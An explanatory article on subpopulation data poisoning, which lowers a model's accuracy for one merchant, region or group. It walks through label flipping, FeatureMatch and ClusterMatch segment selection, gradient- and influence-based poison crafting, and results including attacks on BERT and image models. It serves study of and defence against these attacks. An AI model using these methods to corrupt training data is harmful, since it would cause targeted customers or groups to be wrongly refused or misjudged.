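# Data poisoning that lowers a model's accuracy for one customer or region

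## Data poisoning and models shared by many customers

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data so that the model makes mistakes that suit the attacker. In one form, called a subpopulation attack, the model becomes less accurate for one customer, region or other definable group, while its predictions for everyone else stay about as good as before. This matters most when one model serves many parties, because errors confined to a small share of the data have little effect on any overall score.

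### How a classifier learns, and what poison changes

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, for example payments into fraudulent and legitimate ones. Nobody writes its rules by hand. Engineers collect a training set of records, each paired with the right answer (its label), and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the outputs match the labels as well as possible. The model gives each class a probability. A loss function turns the mismatch between those probabilities and the labels into one number, which is high when the model gave the right answer little probability. The algorithm then takes a small random batch of records, works out how each parameter would have to move to lower the loss on that batch, moves it a little way, and goes on to the next batch:

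$$\theta_{new} = \theta_{old} - \eta \nabla_\theta \ell$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\ell$ for the loss on the batch, $\nabla_\theta \ell$ for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ for the step size.

A large model can more or less memorise its training set, so its accuracy on those records is a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones. Engineers therefore hold some records back. They use a validation set during development to compare versions of the model, choose settings such as the step size and decide when to stop training. They save the test set until the end to estimate how often the finished model errs on new inputs. All three sets usually come from a random split of one pool of records, so a segment that is scarce in the training set is about as scarce in the other two. If someone tampered with the pool before the split, some of the bad records may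 also end up in the validation and test sets.

If an attacker adds a set of poison samples $D_p$ to the clean training set $D$, the training algorithm minimises the loss over $D \cup D_p$, and each poison sample affects the parameters just as a genuine record does. Thousands of correct labels outweigh a few wrong ones where data is plentiful, but where it is sparse, a few dozen wrong labels may be enough to change the model's predictions. The simplest method is label flipping, in which the record looks ordinary and only the label is wrong, such as an honest payment labelled "fraud".

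*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, divides poisoning attacks into three kinds. An indiscriminate attack, also called an availability attack, lowers accuracy everywhere. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues used one to make the spam filter SpamBayes useless while controlling only 1% of its training messages. A targeted attack makes the model misclassify one particular input or a small fixed set of inputs. In a backdoor attack, the poison samples pair a trigger pattern, such as a small patch on an image, with a label the attacker chooses, and the trained model then gives that label to any input with the same pattern.

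Subpopulation attacks fall between targeted attacks and indiscriminate ones, which are also called availability attacks. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020), the main paper on the subject, describes a sliding scale on which the attack becomes a targeted one if the segment shrinks to a single input and an availability attack if it widens to all inputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes subpopulation attacks as targeted poisoning, which is reasonable but hides a difference that matters to a victim. The usual targeted attack works only on inputs that the attacker picked beforehand, whereas a subpopulation attack has to carry over to inputs that nobody has seen yet, such as next month's payments at one shop. It also needs no trigger, so the model gets the victim's customers wrong even when they behave normally.

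### Why one model serves many customers, and who can add to its data

Payment fraud shows why companies pool data. Stripe runs a fraud detector, Radar, for the businesses that use its payment service. Fraud is rare, on the order of one payment in 1,000, according to Stripe's *How we built it*, an engineer's account from 2023. A shop with 20,000 payments a year would therefore see about 20 frauds, far too few to train a good model of its own. Pooling solves this, and more data helps even when there is already enough to train a good model. When Stripe's engineers trained on ten times as many transactions, the model still improved significantly.

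A pooled model can also misjudge individual businesses, because some payments look risky by the standards of the whole network but are normal for one business. Stripe's *Custom fraud models* gives this as a reason for adding a model fitted to a single merchant on top of the global one. Merchants often have information that the network lacks, so Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* asks them to refund and report payments they believe to be fraudulent, and tells them that its models respond to this feedback. This design is sensible, but it means that account holders supply some of the labels, and any system that learns from its customers can be given false ones. There is no sign here that anyone has abused the arrangement, and a payment company can check reports against other evidence, such as cardholder disputes.

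The most obvious threat is an ordinary contributor, and contributing can be very easy. Jagielski and colleagues point out that OpenAI trained its language model GPT-2 on web pages that at least three Reddit users had interacted with, so a handful of Reddit accounts would have been enough to get a page in. A competitor can contribute by opening accounts on the same platform. An insider at the company that runs the model may be able to edit or delete genuine records as well as add false ones. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also lists outside data vendors among the points of entry, and a firm that sells labels is in the same position. Sometimes another program supplies the labels, as in the malware classifiers NIST describes, which are trained on openly submitted files with labels from antivirus signatures.

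An attacker can benefit from making a model fail for just one segment. A competitor might want a rival's honest customers refused at the checkout, since wrongly blocked payments cost a merchant sales. A thief would want the opposite error, so that stolen cards are accepted at the one shop where the thief plans to use them. *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility*, an interactive article, also describes a malware author who wants one family of malicious programs to be classified as harmless, and someone who wants to raise or lower a demographic group's chances in an employment screening model. None of these attackers needs the model to fail elsewhere, and wider failure would give its operator a reason to investigate.

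The closest thing to a real case comes from the antivirus industry, where companies share samples of malicious files. Almost everything about it is disputed. In August 2015 Reuters reported claims by anonymous former employees of Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security firm, that the company had doctored harmless files so that rivals' products would flag the clean originals. Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusation "meritless and simply false". It also told Reuters that in November 2012 an unknown third party had manipulated it into treating files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam as malicious. Krebs on Security (2015) then interviewed the head of Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main Russian competitor, and reported that both firms had experimented with ways to expose vendors who accepted shared intelligence without checking it.

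If Kaspersky's account of 2012 is right, the incident looks much like a subpopulation attack, with errors on the files of a few named companies. It is unclear, though, whether the doctored files changed a trained model or only a list of known threats. There is firmer evidence that people poison classifiers in use more generally. Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that the most common poisoning attack his team saw was "model skewing", in which attackers pollute training data to shift the boundary between what the classifier accepts and what it rejects. Such skewing usually helps the attacker's own material get through and need not target a particular victim.

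### The attacker in the experiments

Jagielski and colleagues' experiments assume an attacker who can add a small number of records to the training set but cannot change or remove anyone else's. The attacker has an auxiliary dataset, drawn from the same distribution as the real training data but sharing no records with it, and enough computing power to train a comparable model on it. The attacker cannot see the real training set or the trained parameters, and cannot alter the inputs the model receives once it is in use. The attacker also knows the loss function and the architecture (the layout of the neural network), though a later experiment removes the knowledge of the architecture.

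Many of these assumptions are modest and fit an outside contributor fairly well, whereas many earlier attacks assumed full knowledge of the training set and the model. The assumption about the auxiliary dataset is more generous to the attacker. Jagielski and colleagues created this dataset by splitting standard research datasets at random, so their attacker has as much data as the victim, from the same source. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, they gave 25,000 training images to each. A rival shop has its own customers' payments, which resemble the target's only to the extent that the two businesses are similar.

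The attacker also chooses the labels of the added records, which is realistic where contributors report their own outcomes but much less so where the operator labels everything itself. An insider could also look up the target's records or relabel them directly, which these rules don't allow. The published results are therefore best read as showing what a well-supplied outsider can achieve.

### From segment attacks to subpopulation attacks

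According to NIST, the first known poisoning attack took place in 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Researchers studying recommender systems fed false data to learning algorithms slightly earlier, which they called "shilling", and were the first to aim such data at a segment of users.

*Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, an August 2005 workshop paper by Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, described a "segmented attack" on collaborative filtering, which uses other users' ratings to predict how a user will rate an item. The attacker creates fake user profiles that give the top rating to the film being promoted and to a few films that the chosen audience loves, and the lowest rating to everything else. The algorithm then treats the promoted film as similar to those favourites and recommends it to people who like them.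 The researchers tested the attack on 100,000 real ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. They targeted horror fans, defined as users who had given at least four out of five to any three of *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*.

In a follow-up from the same group, *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems*, Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues added about ten fake profiles, equal to 1% of the users. The average effect across all users was unremarkable, but among horror fans the promoted film's predicted rating rose by about 0.6 points on the five-point scale, even with the more resistant of the two standard algorithms. (Williams and colleagues credit a January 2005 workshop paper with introducing this segment attack. Burke, Mobasher and colleagues (2005) presented a version that November in *Segment-Based Injection Attacks against Collaborative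 Filtering Recommender Systems*.) Subpopulation attacks pose the same difficulty, because an average can hide harm to a few users. The segment attack, however, aimed to promote a product to an audience, not to make the recommender worse for horror fans across the board.

The term "subpopulation attack" appeared in December 2019 in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, a short paper that Jagielski, Hand and Oprea presented at a workshop on AI in financial services. They argued that when data is very diverse, a complex model's performance on one group can become uncorrelated with its performance on another. They considered finance especially exposed because consumer behaviour varies so much and the datasets are too large for anyone to inspect every record. The paper cites none of the recommender work, so the two lines of research seem to have arrived independently at the idea of targeting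 a segment. The full study, under the same title, followed in 2020, with a conference version in 2021. Later papers that used the term include *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) and *Fragile Giants* (2024).

### An example with 100 merchants

Suppose a payment company trains one fraud model on 100,000 labelled payments, 1,000 from each of 100 merchants. Each merchant's segment share, $w$, is therefore 1%. An attacker wants the model to fail for one merchant, a ticket seller, but keep working for the other 99. The attacker adds payments that look like the ticket seller's normal sales but are labelled "fraud". Even 1,000 poison samples, one for each of the ticket seller's genuine records, would make up slightly less than 1% of the enlarged training set.

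Real merchants differ enormously in size. The example also assumes that the clean model classifies 90% of payments correctly at every merchant, a round number chosen for simplicity that doesn't describe real fraud detection. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a model that approved everything would be 99.9% accurate but catch no fraud, so companies like Stripe track measures such as the share of frauds caught and the share of good payments blocked.

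If a second ticket seller on the same platform poisoned the data, and its payments look just like the target's, the model will start to refuse payments from the attacker's own customers too. The attack can stay narrow only if something in the records, perhaps the price range or the buyers' city, sets the target's payments apart.

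## What makes an attack specific to a segment

If the model in the merchant example also refuses the second ticket seller's customers, the attack has spread beyond its target. To quantify this, Jagielski and colleagues use a rule to identify which inputs belong to the target segment, then measure the damage inside and outside it separately.

### The filter function and the two measures of damage

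Jagielski and colleagues use a deliberately loose definition of a segment: a set of inputs that are close to each other by some measure of distance. For customers or regions, the distance can be 0 between two records from the same group and 1 between records from different groups. For photographs, they compare the internal representations that a trained network computes, which capture similarity better than raw pixels do.

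The attacker picks the segment by choosing a filter function, $F$. It takes an input $x$ and returns 1 if the input belongs to the segment and 0 if it doesn't. In the merchant example, $F(x) = 1$ for the target's payments and $F(x) = 0$ for everyone else's. Let $M$ be the model trained on the clean training set $D$ alone, and $M_p$ the model trained on $D$ together with the poison samples $D_p$. Target damage, $T$, and collateral damage, $C$, are then:

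$$T = P(M_p(x) \neq y \mid F(x) = 1) - P(M(x) \neq y \mid F(x) = 1)$$

$$C = P(M_p(x) \neq y \mid F(x) = 0) - P(M(x) \neq y \mid F(x) = 0)$$

Each $P$ is the probability that a model's answer for a new input $x$ differs from the correct label $y$. The condition after the bar restricts $x$ to inputs inside or outside the segment. Target damage, $T$, is the share of the segment's inputs that the poisoned model gets wrong, minus the share that the clean model gets wrong. Collateral damage, $C$, is the same difference for inputs outside the segment. Suppose the ticket seller's error rate rises from 10% to 50%, while the error rate across the other 99 merchants rises from 10% to 10.2%. Then $T$ is 40 percentage points and $C$ is 0.2 points.

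$T$ is a net figure. If, out of 100 payments, the poison makes the model wrong on 45 it used to get right and right on 5 it used to get wrong, $T$ is 40 points. It also counts every error alike, although a competitor wants honest payments refused and a thief wants stolen cards accepted. Jagielski and colleagues note that a small change to the formula would count only errors where the model predicts a class the attacker chose. They consider an attack good if it has a large $T$, a small $C$ and few poison samples, but they set no threshold for success, so how specific an attack is is a matter of degree.

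*Fragile Giants* uses a slightly different version, in which the attacker flips labels already in the training set instead of adding records. It also averages over the models that training might produce, since two runs on the same data can give different models. Averaging matters for a small segment, where a difference of a few test records between one clean model and one poisoned model could easily be luck.

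Both measurements use inputs that neither the attacker nor the training algorithm had access to, because a model can memorise a poisoned record without changing its predictions for similar ones. Jagielski and colleagues contrast this with an earlier attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, which targeted a fixed set of pictures of green cars. Nobody checked whether the model also failed on other green cars.

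The formulas put targeted and availability attacks at opposite ends of a scale. If the filter function picks out a single input, the segment has no other members for the damage to spread to. If it picks out every input, $T$ is the rise in overall error and $C$ has nothing to measure. In practice, a segment can be too small to measure well before it shrinks to a single input. When Jagielski and colleagues divided their data into 400 segments, some had no records in the test set, so $T$ could not be measured for them.

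### Backdoors and natural triggers

A backdoor works only when the input contains its trigger, so someone has to alter the inputs once the model is in use. To harm the ticket seller this way, a competitor would have to get the trigger into honest customers' payments. *CARVY-FL* (2026) also distinguishes attacks on inputs that have certain characteristics from backdoor attacks, which need a special pattern embedded in the input. The paper is about federated learning, in which many parties train one model without pooling their records.

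A successful backdoor barely changes any segment's score on an ordinary test set, because the set contains no triggers. A subpopulation attack does show up in such a test set if it has enough correctly labelled records from the segment and someone scores them separately.

A regional spelling can make it hard to distinguish a subpopulation attack from a backdoor. Suppose people in one region spell a common word in their own way, and an attacker poisons a text classifier so that it fails on messages with that spelling. The spelling works like a trigger, but the region's residents supply it themselves. Jagielski and colleagues would count this as a subpopulation attack. They also include in that category a poisoning attack on machine translation that corrupts every translation containing a chosen word. An outsider who copied the spelling to get a message misclassified would be using the same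 model as if it had a backdoor. The difference therefore depends on where the pattern in the input comes from, and one poisoned model can allow both attacks.

The spelling example also shows how an average can make an attack look more specific than it is. Suppose the region sends 1% of all messages, the spelling appears in 60% of them and in 2% of messages from elsewhere, and the poison raises the error rate on messages with the spelling by 50 points. Then $T$ is 30 points for the region, and $C$ is only 1 point for everyone else. But everyone else sends 99 times as many messages, so the attack causes more than three times as many extra errors outside the region as inside it.

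### Fairness attacks

A fairness attack aims to widen a gap between groups, and a gap can widen without anyone becoming worse off. Suppose a lender's model approves half of the applicants in each of two groups. Poison leads the model to approve another 20% of group A, none of whom can repay, and changes nothing for group B. The gap in approvals goes from zero to 20 points, yet no applicant has lost a loan and $T$ for group B is zero. Poison can also harm its target while narrowing a gap. If a model is 98% accurate for one merchant and 90% accurate for the rest, poison that lowers its accuracy for that merchant to 90% does 8 points of target damage and closes the gap.

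The first work on such attacks appeared in 2020, at about the same time as the full study of subpopulation attacks. In *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020) adjusted poison samples step by step so that the model would give fewer favourable outcomes to an unprivileged group and more to a privileged one. On artificial data, the attack mainly increased undeserved favourable outcomes in the privileged group, and wrongful refusals in the unprivileged group fell. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending by 6,167 people in Broward County, Florida, wrongful refusals in the unprivileged group rose. Only this result looks much like a subpopulation attack, although the privileged group also received more errors in its favour. Accuracy fell moderately, but when the attacker had no access to the real model or its training data, the attack became erratic and reduced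 accuracy much more once poison passed about 20%.

*On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (Chang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) instead describes attacks meant to lower overall accuracy. The targets were models trained to make errors equally often in two groups, among people with the same true outcome. In the weaker version of the attack, the attacker could only choose which genuine records to add, not invent records or change labels. The most effective poison samples came mostly from the smallest subgroup, Black defendants with the less common label. To equalise errors across the groups, training then lowered accuracy on the white majority, whereas without the fairness constraint the minority lost more accuracy.

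The attack also undid the fairness that the constraint was meant to provide. Poison equal to 10% of the clean data raised the gap between the groups on test data from 0.06 to 0.37 for a model trained to keep it at 0.01. An unconstrained model had a gap of 0.21 without poison. Chang and colleagues had moved the hardest records from the clean data to the attacker's pool, which helped the attack, so these figures are probably high. In subpopulation attacks too, poison samples from one group can do most of their harm to another, so an operator who finds suspicious records in one segment can't assume that this segment is the victim.

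*Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) added a setting that lets the attacker trade accuracy against unfairness. In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) used two other attacks by the same group as baselines. They built their own attack on the theory of naive Bayes classifiers. A naive Bayes classifier scores each possible outcome by multiplying how common the outcome is by how common each of the person's characteristics is among people with that outcome, and predicts the outcome with the highest score.

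Chan and Tong want predictions to depend on group membership alone, with a favourable outcome (1) for everyone in the advantaged group (also coded 1) and an unfavourable one (0) for everyone in the other group (0). Their poison samples always carry the label that matches the group. For a person in group $s$ with other characteristics $x_1, \ldots, x_K$, the score for outcome $s$ divided by the score for the opposite outcome is:

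$$\frac{P(Y=s)}{P(Y=1-s)} \cdot \frac{P(S=s \mid Y=s)}{P(S=s \mid Y=1-s)} \cdot \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{P(x_i \mid Y=s)}{P(x_i \mid Y=1-s)}$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome and $S$ is the group. The attacker adds enough records of each type to make the two outcomes equally common, so the left-hand fraction is 1. Every added record links group to outcome, so the middle fraction grows without limit. The attacker also chooses the other characteristics so that they no longer help predict the outcome, which brings the product on the right towards 1. With enough poison, group membership outweighs everything else about the person. This proof covers only naive Bayes and allows unlimited poison. In practice, Chan and Tong train a stand-in model, look for real records where its prediction doesn't yet match the outcome linked to the person's group, and add copies of those records labelled with that outcome.

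They tested the attack on groups defined by gender, using four types of model and three datasets (German credit records, drug use and COMPAS). When they added as many poison samples as there were clean records, the largest gap between the groups in true or false positive rates reached its maximum of 1 in four of the twelve combinations. The baselines never reached 1. In their abstract, they describe the loss of accuracy as comparable to that of earlier attacks or slightly worse, but with this many poison samples it was usually much worse. Accuracy fell by at least 18 points in eleven of the twelve combinations, and by about 41 points for naive Bayes on both German credit and COMPAS. An operator who looked only at overall accuracy would notice most of these attacks.

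Much of that loss follows from the attack's goal. Based on the proportions that Chan and Tong report, a classifier that decided purely by gender would be right about 51% of the time on the COMPAS data. On the German credit data, such a classifier would misclassify about 64% of the advantaged group and only 27% of the other group, because most people in both groups have the unfavourable label. The group that the attack favours can therefore have the higher error rate. Fairness gaps and target damage are different measures, and a large value of one is weak evidence about the other.

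### Harm without an attacker

Many models perform badly on some segments because the training data contains few records from them. Target damage excludes these errors because it subtracts the clean model's errors. If the clean model was already wrong on 30% of a small merchant's payments and poisoning changes nothing, $T$ is zero. In practice, though, an operator who suspects poisoning usually has no clean model to compare with.

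Collecting more data from the segment to see whether the problem goes away is not a reliable test either. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, combined intensive-care records from 12 US hospitals and found no significant link between a patient group's share of the training data and its accuracy. At one hospital, adding records from any other hospital improved accuracy overall and for white and Black patients, but nearly always lowered it for patients in the category "Other". Each test used only 400 patients, so the figures for the smallest groups are noisy, but someone investigating a subpopulation attack would look for this same pattern.

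Drift means that the world has changed since the engineers collected the training data. If the ticket seller starts selling expensive festival passes, a fraud model may begin to refuse them even though nobody has altered its training set. In the definition of $T$, both models receive the same inputs, so a change in the inputs alone doesn't count as damage. An operator who instead compares this month's error rate with last month's needs other evidence to tell drift from an attack.

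Unpoisoned data from one region can also make a shared model worse for another. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, trained models to detect diseases in chest X-rays from one hospital, then added X-rays from a second. They split the test patients into four groups, those with and without the disease at each hospital, and recorded the lowest accuracy among the groups. Adding the second hospital's X-rays reduced this figure in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though the test patients came from the same two hospitals as the training data.

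The likely reason is that the model learns a shortcut. Pneumonia appears in about 7% of the X-rays in one of the datasets and 1% in another, so a model can improve its average score by identifying which hospital an image came from and guessing accordingly. This raises accuracy for patients who fit the pattern and lowers it for those who don't, such as people with pneumonia at the hospital where it is rare. Accuracy moved this way in 37 of the 47 cases. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) describes the broader trade-off: more records help a model, but records from a dissimilar source can do more harm than good, sometimes for the worst-served group and sometimes overall.

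In language models, training on one language can also worsen performance in another. *Interference Matrix* (2025) measured this effect among 83 languages and found that one language often harms another more than it is harmed in return. Languages with little data were harmed more and were also more likely to harm others. *ATLAS* (2025) measured transfer between 30 languages and also found interference between some pairs, though related languages such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped each other.

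The formulas may well return a large $T$ and a small $C$ even when $D_p$ consists of X-rays or Catalan text collected in good faith. Under the definition, $D_p$ is an attack only if someone built it to produce those values, which can't be determined from the values themselves. Correct labels don't rule out an attack, since Chang and colleagues' weaker attacker did considerable harm just by choosing which genuine, correctly labelled records to include.

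### When a model can tell a segment apart

Suppose that two merchants have identical customers and that the model's inputs don't include the merchant's name. Each payment is then equally likely to come from either merchant, so any model, poisoned or clean, has the same expected error rate on both. If $T$ is 40 points for the target, the second merchant also loses 40 points. But the second merchant is one of 99 outside the segment, and if the other 98 are unharmed, $C$ is only 0.4 points. A low $C$ therefore doesn't rule out equally severe harm to another merchant.

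Partial overlap limits the attacker in the same way. The total variation distance between two merchants' payments, $d$, is the largest difference between the probabilities that their distributions assign to the same set of labelled payments. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Any model's error rates on the two merchants differ by at most $d$. If $d$ is 0.1 and the error rates were equal before the attack, an attack that lowers accuracy on the target by 40 points lowers it on the other merchant by at least 30. Jagielski and colleagues say less formally that the attacker has to choose a segment that is separable from the rest of the data to keep collateral damage small.

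Adding the merchant's name to the inputs would make the two merchants separable and allow an attack on just one of them. Leaving the name out doesn't necessarily protect either merchant, because price, city and time of purchase may identify a merchant almost as well. The filter function can also use information the model lacks, so an operator who keeps merchant names alongside the test records can still measure $T$ for each merchant.

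Jagielski and colleagues tested this kind of case with UTKFace, a set of face photographs. Their model classified gender from the pixels alone, but they defined the segments by race and age band. The most vulnerable segment was people over 60 in a category that combines Latino and Middle Eastern faces. After they added faces from this segment with the wrong gender label, the model's accuracy on it fell from 100% to 60%. The network had evidently learned enough about age and race from the pixels to treat these people differently. $T$ for this segment was exactly 40 points at all three poisoning rates, which suggests that the test set contained very few such faces. Across the ten worst-hit segments, the average damage was between 5 and 14 points, depending on the poisoning rate.

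The X-ray models are stronger evidence that a network can learn a segment's identity without receiving it as an input. Compton and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the internal representations of networks trained only to detect disease. The classifier identified the hospital almost perfectly, even for hospitals whose images were not used to train the networks, while the same representations gave only 70–80% accuracy on the disease. A separate network, trained to recognise hospitals, distinguished two of the datasets from the other two with 99.6% accuracy using only an eight-by-eight-pixel patch from the centre of the image.

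## How published attacks choose and harm a segment

If a network has already learned to tell hospitals apart, poison aimed at one hospital can lower the network's accuracy on that hospital's patients while mostly sparing patients elsewhere. Jagielski and colleagues used this idea to build an attack that first chooses a segment and then makes poison samples for it. Earlier researchers had mostly taken the target as given and worked on making the poison stronger.

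### Choosing by attribute or by cluster

FeatureMatch chooses a segment by exact matching on recorded attributes. The attacker specifies values for attributes such as gender and education level, and the filter function returns 1 for records that match all of them. The attributes can be columns the model uses or separate annotations, such as the race and age recorded for each UTKFace photograph. A customer number or region code would work just as well, so FeatureMatch is the obvious method for an attacker targeting a particular customer or region.

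ClusterMatch needs no recorded attributes. The attacker trains a stand-in model on the auxiliary dataset, runs the same records through it, and collects one internal layer's outputs for each record. Principal component analysis shortens these lists of numbers while keeping the directions in which the records differ most. The k-means algorithm then sorts the records into clusters (100 in the main experiments). It starts with one centre point per cluster, assigns each record to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its records, and repeats until the centres settle. The attacker then picks a cluster, and any new input that is nearer to its centre than to any other belongs to the segment.

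These clusters only loosely match categories that a person would use. On UTKFace, one consisted mainly of older white men, another mostly of older women, and a third mostly of men with beards or darker skin. It matters more whether the model treats the records in a cluster alike. In a test on CIFAR-10 with a small network, accuracy on the five worst-hit segments fell by an average of 18.7 percentage points when clusters were based on raw pixels, and by 32.7 points when they were based on the network's last internal layer.

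An attacker who has a general kind of target in mind but is flexible about the details can also use ClusterMatch. Jagielski and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a self-driving car to misread street signs and uses clustering to find the signs that are easiest to attack.

### Why separation keeps the damage narrow

Suppose a fraud model looks only at price and can use only one cutoff, refusing payments above $100. A ticket seller that charges between $80 and $100 is easy to target alone. If poisoned training data lowers the cutoff to $80, the model refuses all of that seller's payments, and other merchants lose payments only if they sell in the same range. A seller that charges between $40 and $50 is much harder to target alone, because the cutoff has to drop to $40, and the model then also refuses everything between $50 and $100.

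The 2019 workshop paper illustrates this with a drawing of two groups of points and a classifier that can only separate classes with a straight line. An attacker can shift the line to misclassify one group and few other points, but any line that misclassifies the other group also misclassifies a large share of the remaining points.

A more flexible model could refuse payments between $40 and $50 and accept those above and below. Training favours this, because refusing an honest payment outside that range increases the loss on another merchant's correctly labelled records. Where there are enough of those records, they keep the model's predictions from changing. If the target is alone in its price range, there are few correct labels nearby to counter the poison and few other customers to harm. Jagielski and colleagues accordingly say that the flipped labels harm the target and the filter function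 keeps collateral damage low.

### Making the poison by flipping labels

Most published results come from label flipping. If the segment has $m$ clean training records, the attacker takes $\alpha m$ records from the same segment of the auxiliary dataset, gives them all one wrong label and adds them to the training set. With more than two classes, the attacker uses the wrong label with the highest loss, which is the one to which the clean model assigns the lowest probability.

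The poisoning rate, α, is the number of poison samples divided by the number of clean records in the segment, not in the whole dataset. At α = 2, the segment has twice as many poison samples as clean records, but if the segment makes up 0.5% of the dataset, the poison makes the dataset only 1% bigger.

Label flipping works on tables, text and images because the attacker doesn't have to invent any records. But it is fairly weak. According to *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, stronger attacks change the contents of the records as well as the labels.

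### Adjusting the records

Jagielski and colleagues tried two ways of changing the contents of the poisoned images. Both start with label-flipped images and alter the pixels in small steps so that each image does more harm. Both estimate the effect of each step, because retraining the model every time to measure it would take far too long.

Influence functions estimate how the loss on a chosen input would change if one training record changed slightly. They approximate the loss around the clean model's parameters with a quadratic surface. The Hessian, a table of second derivatives with one row and one column for each parameter, gives the curvature of that surface. The larger UTKFace network has 134 million parameters, so its full Hessian would have about 18 quadrillion entries. Researchers use approximations that avoid building the full table, but the calculation is still slow.

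The other method, gradient optimisation, ignores the curvature and treats poisoning as a single training step. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss on records from the segment that carry the attacker's wrong label, and $g_p$ the gradient on the poison samples. A step of size $\eta$ on the poison moves the parameters by $-\eta g_p$, which changes the loss on the wrongly labelled records by about:

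$$-\eta \, g_a \cdot g_p$$

If the gradients $g_a$ and $g_p$ point in similar directions, the model moves towards the attacker's label, so the attacker adjusts the pixels to make $g_a \cdot g_p$ as large as possible.

The team tried gradient optimisation and influence functions only on the UTKFace images, because pixels can change by tiny amounts, while words and categories such as marital status can't. On a small network with only the last layer trained, the average target damage over ten segments was 8.4 points for label flipping at α = 1, 15.5 for gradient optimisation and 38.6 for influence functions. Gradient optimisation took about 40 seconds per attack, and influence functions took 5.4 hours.

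On the large network, where training changed every layer, gradient optimisation did less damage than plain label flipping, with 18.2 points against 23.5 at α = 1 and 18.5 against 31.8 at α = 2. There is no result for influence functions, because each attack would have taken more than a day. Jagielski and colleagues link gradient optimisation's failure to other research showing that influence functions become unreliable on deep networks. This offers little reassurance to anyone running a large model, since label flipping, the attack that needs the least computation, did nearly three times as much damage on the large network as on the small one.

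### How the experiments work

The main study uses four public datasets. UCI Adult has 48,843 rows of demographic information, and the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. UTKFace has about 20,000 photographs once those of young children are removed, and the model predicts gender. CIFAR-10 contains small pictures, and the model identifies the object in each. The IMDB dataset has 50,000 film reviews, which the model classifies as positive or negative.

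The victim's training data, the attacker's auxiliary data and the test records never overlap. For UTKFace, they contain 7,000, 7,000 and 6,054 images.

The models range from a network with ten hidden units, used for UCI Adult, to VGG-16, an image network already trained on a much larger photo collection, and BERT, a Google language model with 110 million parameters. For UTKFace and IMDB, the team tried both light training, which changes only the last part of the network, and full training, which changes all of it.

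Nearly all the figures describe the segments that were harmed most. The team attacked many segments one at a time, then reported the result for the worst-hit segment and the averages for the worst five and worst ten. These figures show what an attacker can achieve against a good target, but they are little help in estimating the harm to a typical segment.

Choosing the worst-hit segments after seeing the results also exaggerates the damage. Suppose the poison does nothing, but retraining the model gives each test record a 5% chance of becoming newly wrong and a 5% chance of becoming newly right. With 100 segments of 20 test records each, the five worst would still appear to lose about 14 points of accuracy on average. With 100 test records per segment, they would appear to lose about 6 points. Small losses in small segments are therefore weak evidence that an attack worked, but a loss of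 50 or 60 points in a reasonably large segment is far more than chance could produce.

### Results on tables and faces

On UCI Adult, the team defined segments by education level, race and gender, and left out any with fewer than 10 or more than 100 records. At α = 2, the worst-hit segment lost 25 points of accuracy, and the five worst-hit segments lost an average of 19.5 points. When the team defined segments by clustering instead, the worst-hit segment lost 66.7 points.

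The results for attributes are noisy. The worst-hit segment lost 46.7 points at α = 1, so doubling the poison seems to have almost halved the damage. A small number of test records is a more likely explanation than more wrong labels helping the victim. The average loss for the worst ten segments rose more consistently with the amount of poison, from 10.3 points at α = 0.5 to 14.8 and then 16.0.

UTKFace allows a closer comparison because the same small network was used for both kinds of segment. The table gives target damage in percentage points. The cluster averages are calculated from the published figures for individual segments.

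| Poisoning rate α | By attribute: worst | Worst five | Worst ten | By cluster: worst | Worst five | Worst ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 9 | 5 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| 1 | 40 | 14 | 9 | 26 | 18 | 14 |
| 2 | 40 | 19 | 14 | 48 | 31 | 25 |

The constant 40 in the attribute column comes from the very small segment of over-60s described earlier. Excluding that segment, clusters did worse at every rate. At α = 0.5, most of these averages are small enough that chance could explain much of them.

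The workshop paper reports a more extreme case on UCI Adult, where adding 78 poison samples, less than 1% of the training set, cut accuracy on a cluster of 47 training records from 100% to 7.7%. But with 94 poison samples, the same kind of attack lowered accuracy on the worst-hit cluster by only 66.7 points, so the exact figures are again not very reliable, even though they are averages over three runs.

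Collateral damage in that case reached 3.1 points at some poisoning rates. Because the cluster makes up only 0.6% of the data, collateral damage of that size would add more errors than a target damage of 92 points. Out of 10,000 new inputs, about 60 would come from the cluster, and the model would get roughly 55 more of them wrong. It would also get about 308 more of the other inputs wrong. FeatureMatch caused less collateral damage, never more than 0.9 points for its worst-hit segment.

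### Results on pictures and reviews

The strongest results come from CIFAR-10 and VGG-16 with every layer trained. At α = 1, the five worst-hit clusters lost an average of 61.6 percentage points of accuracy. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, or about 100 per cluster, so chance explains very little of the drop.

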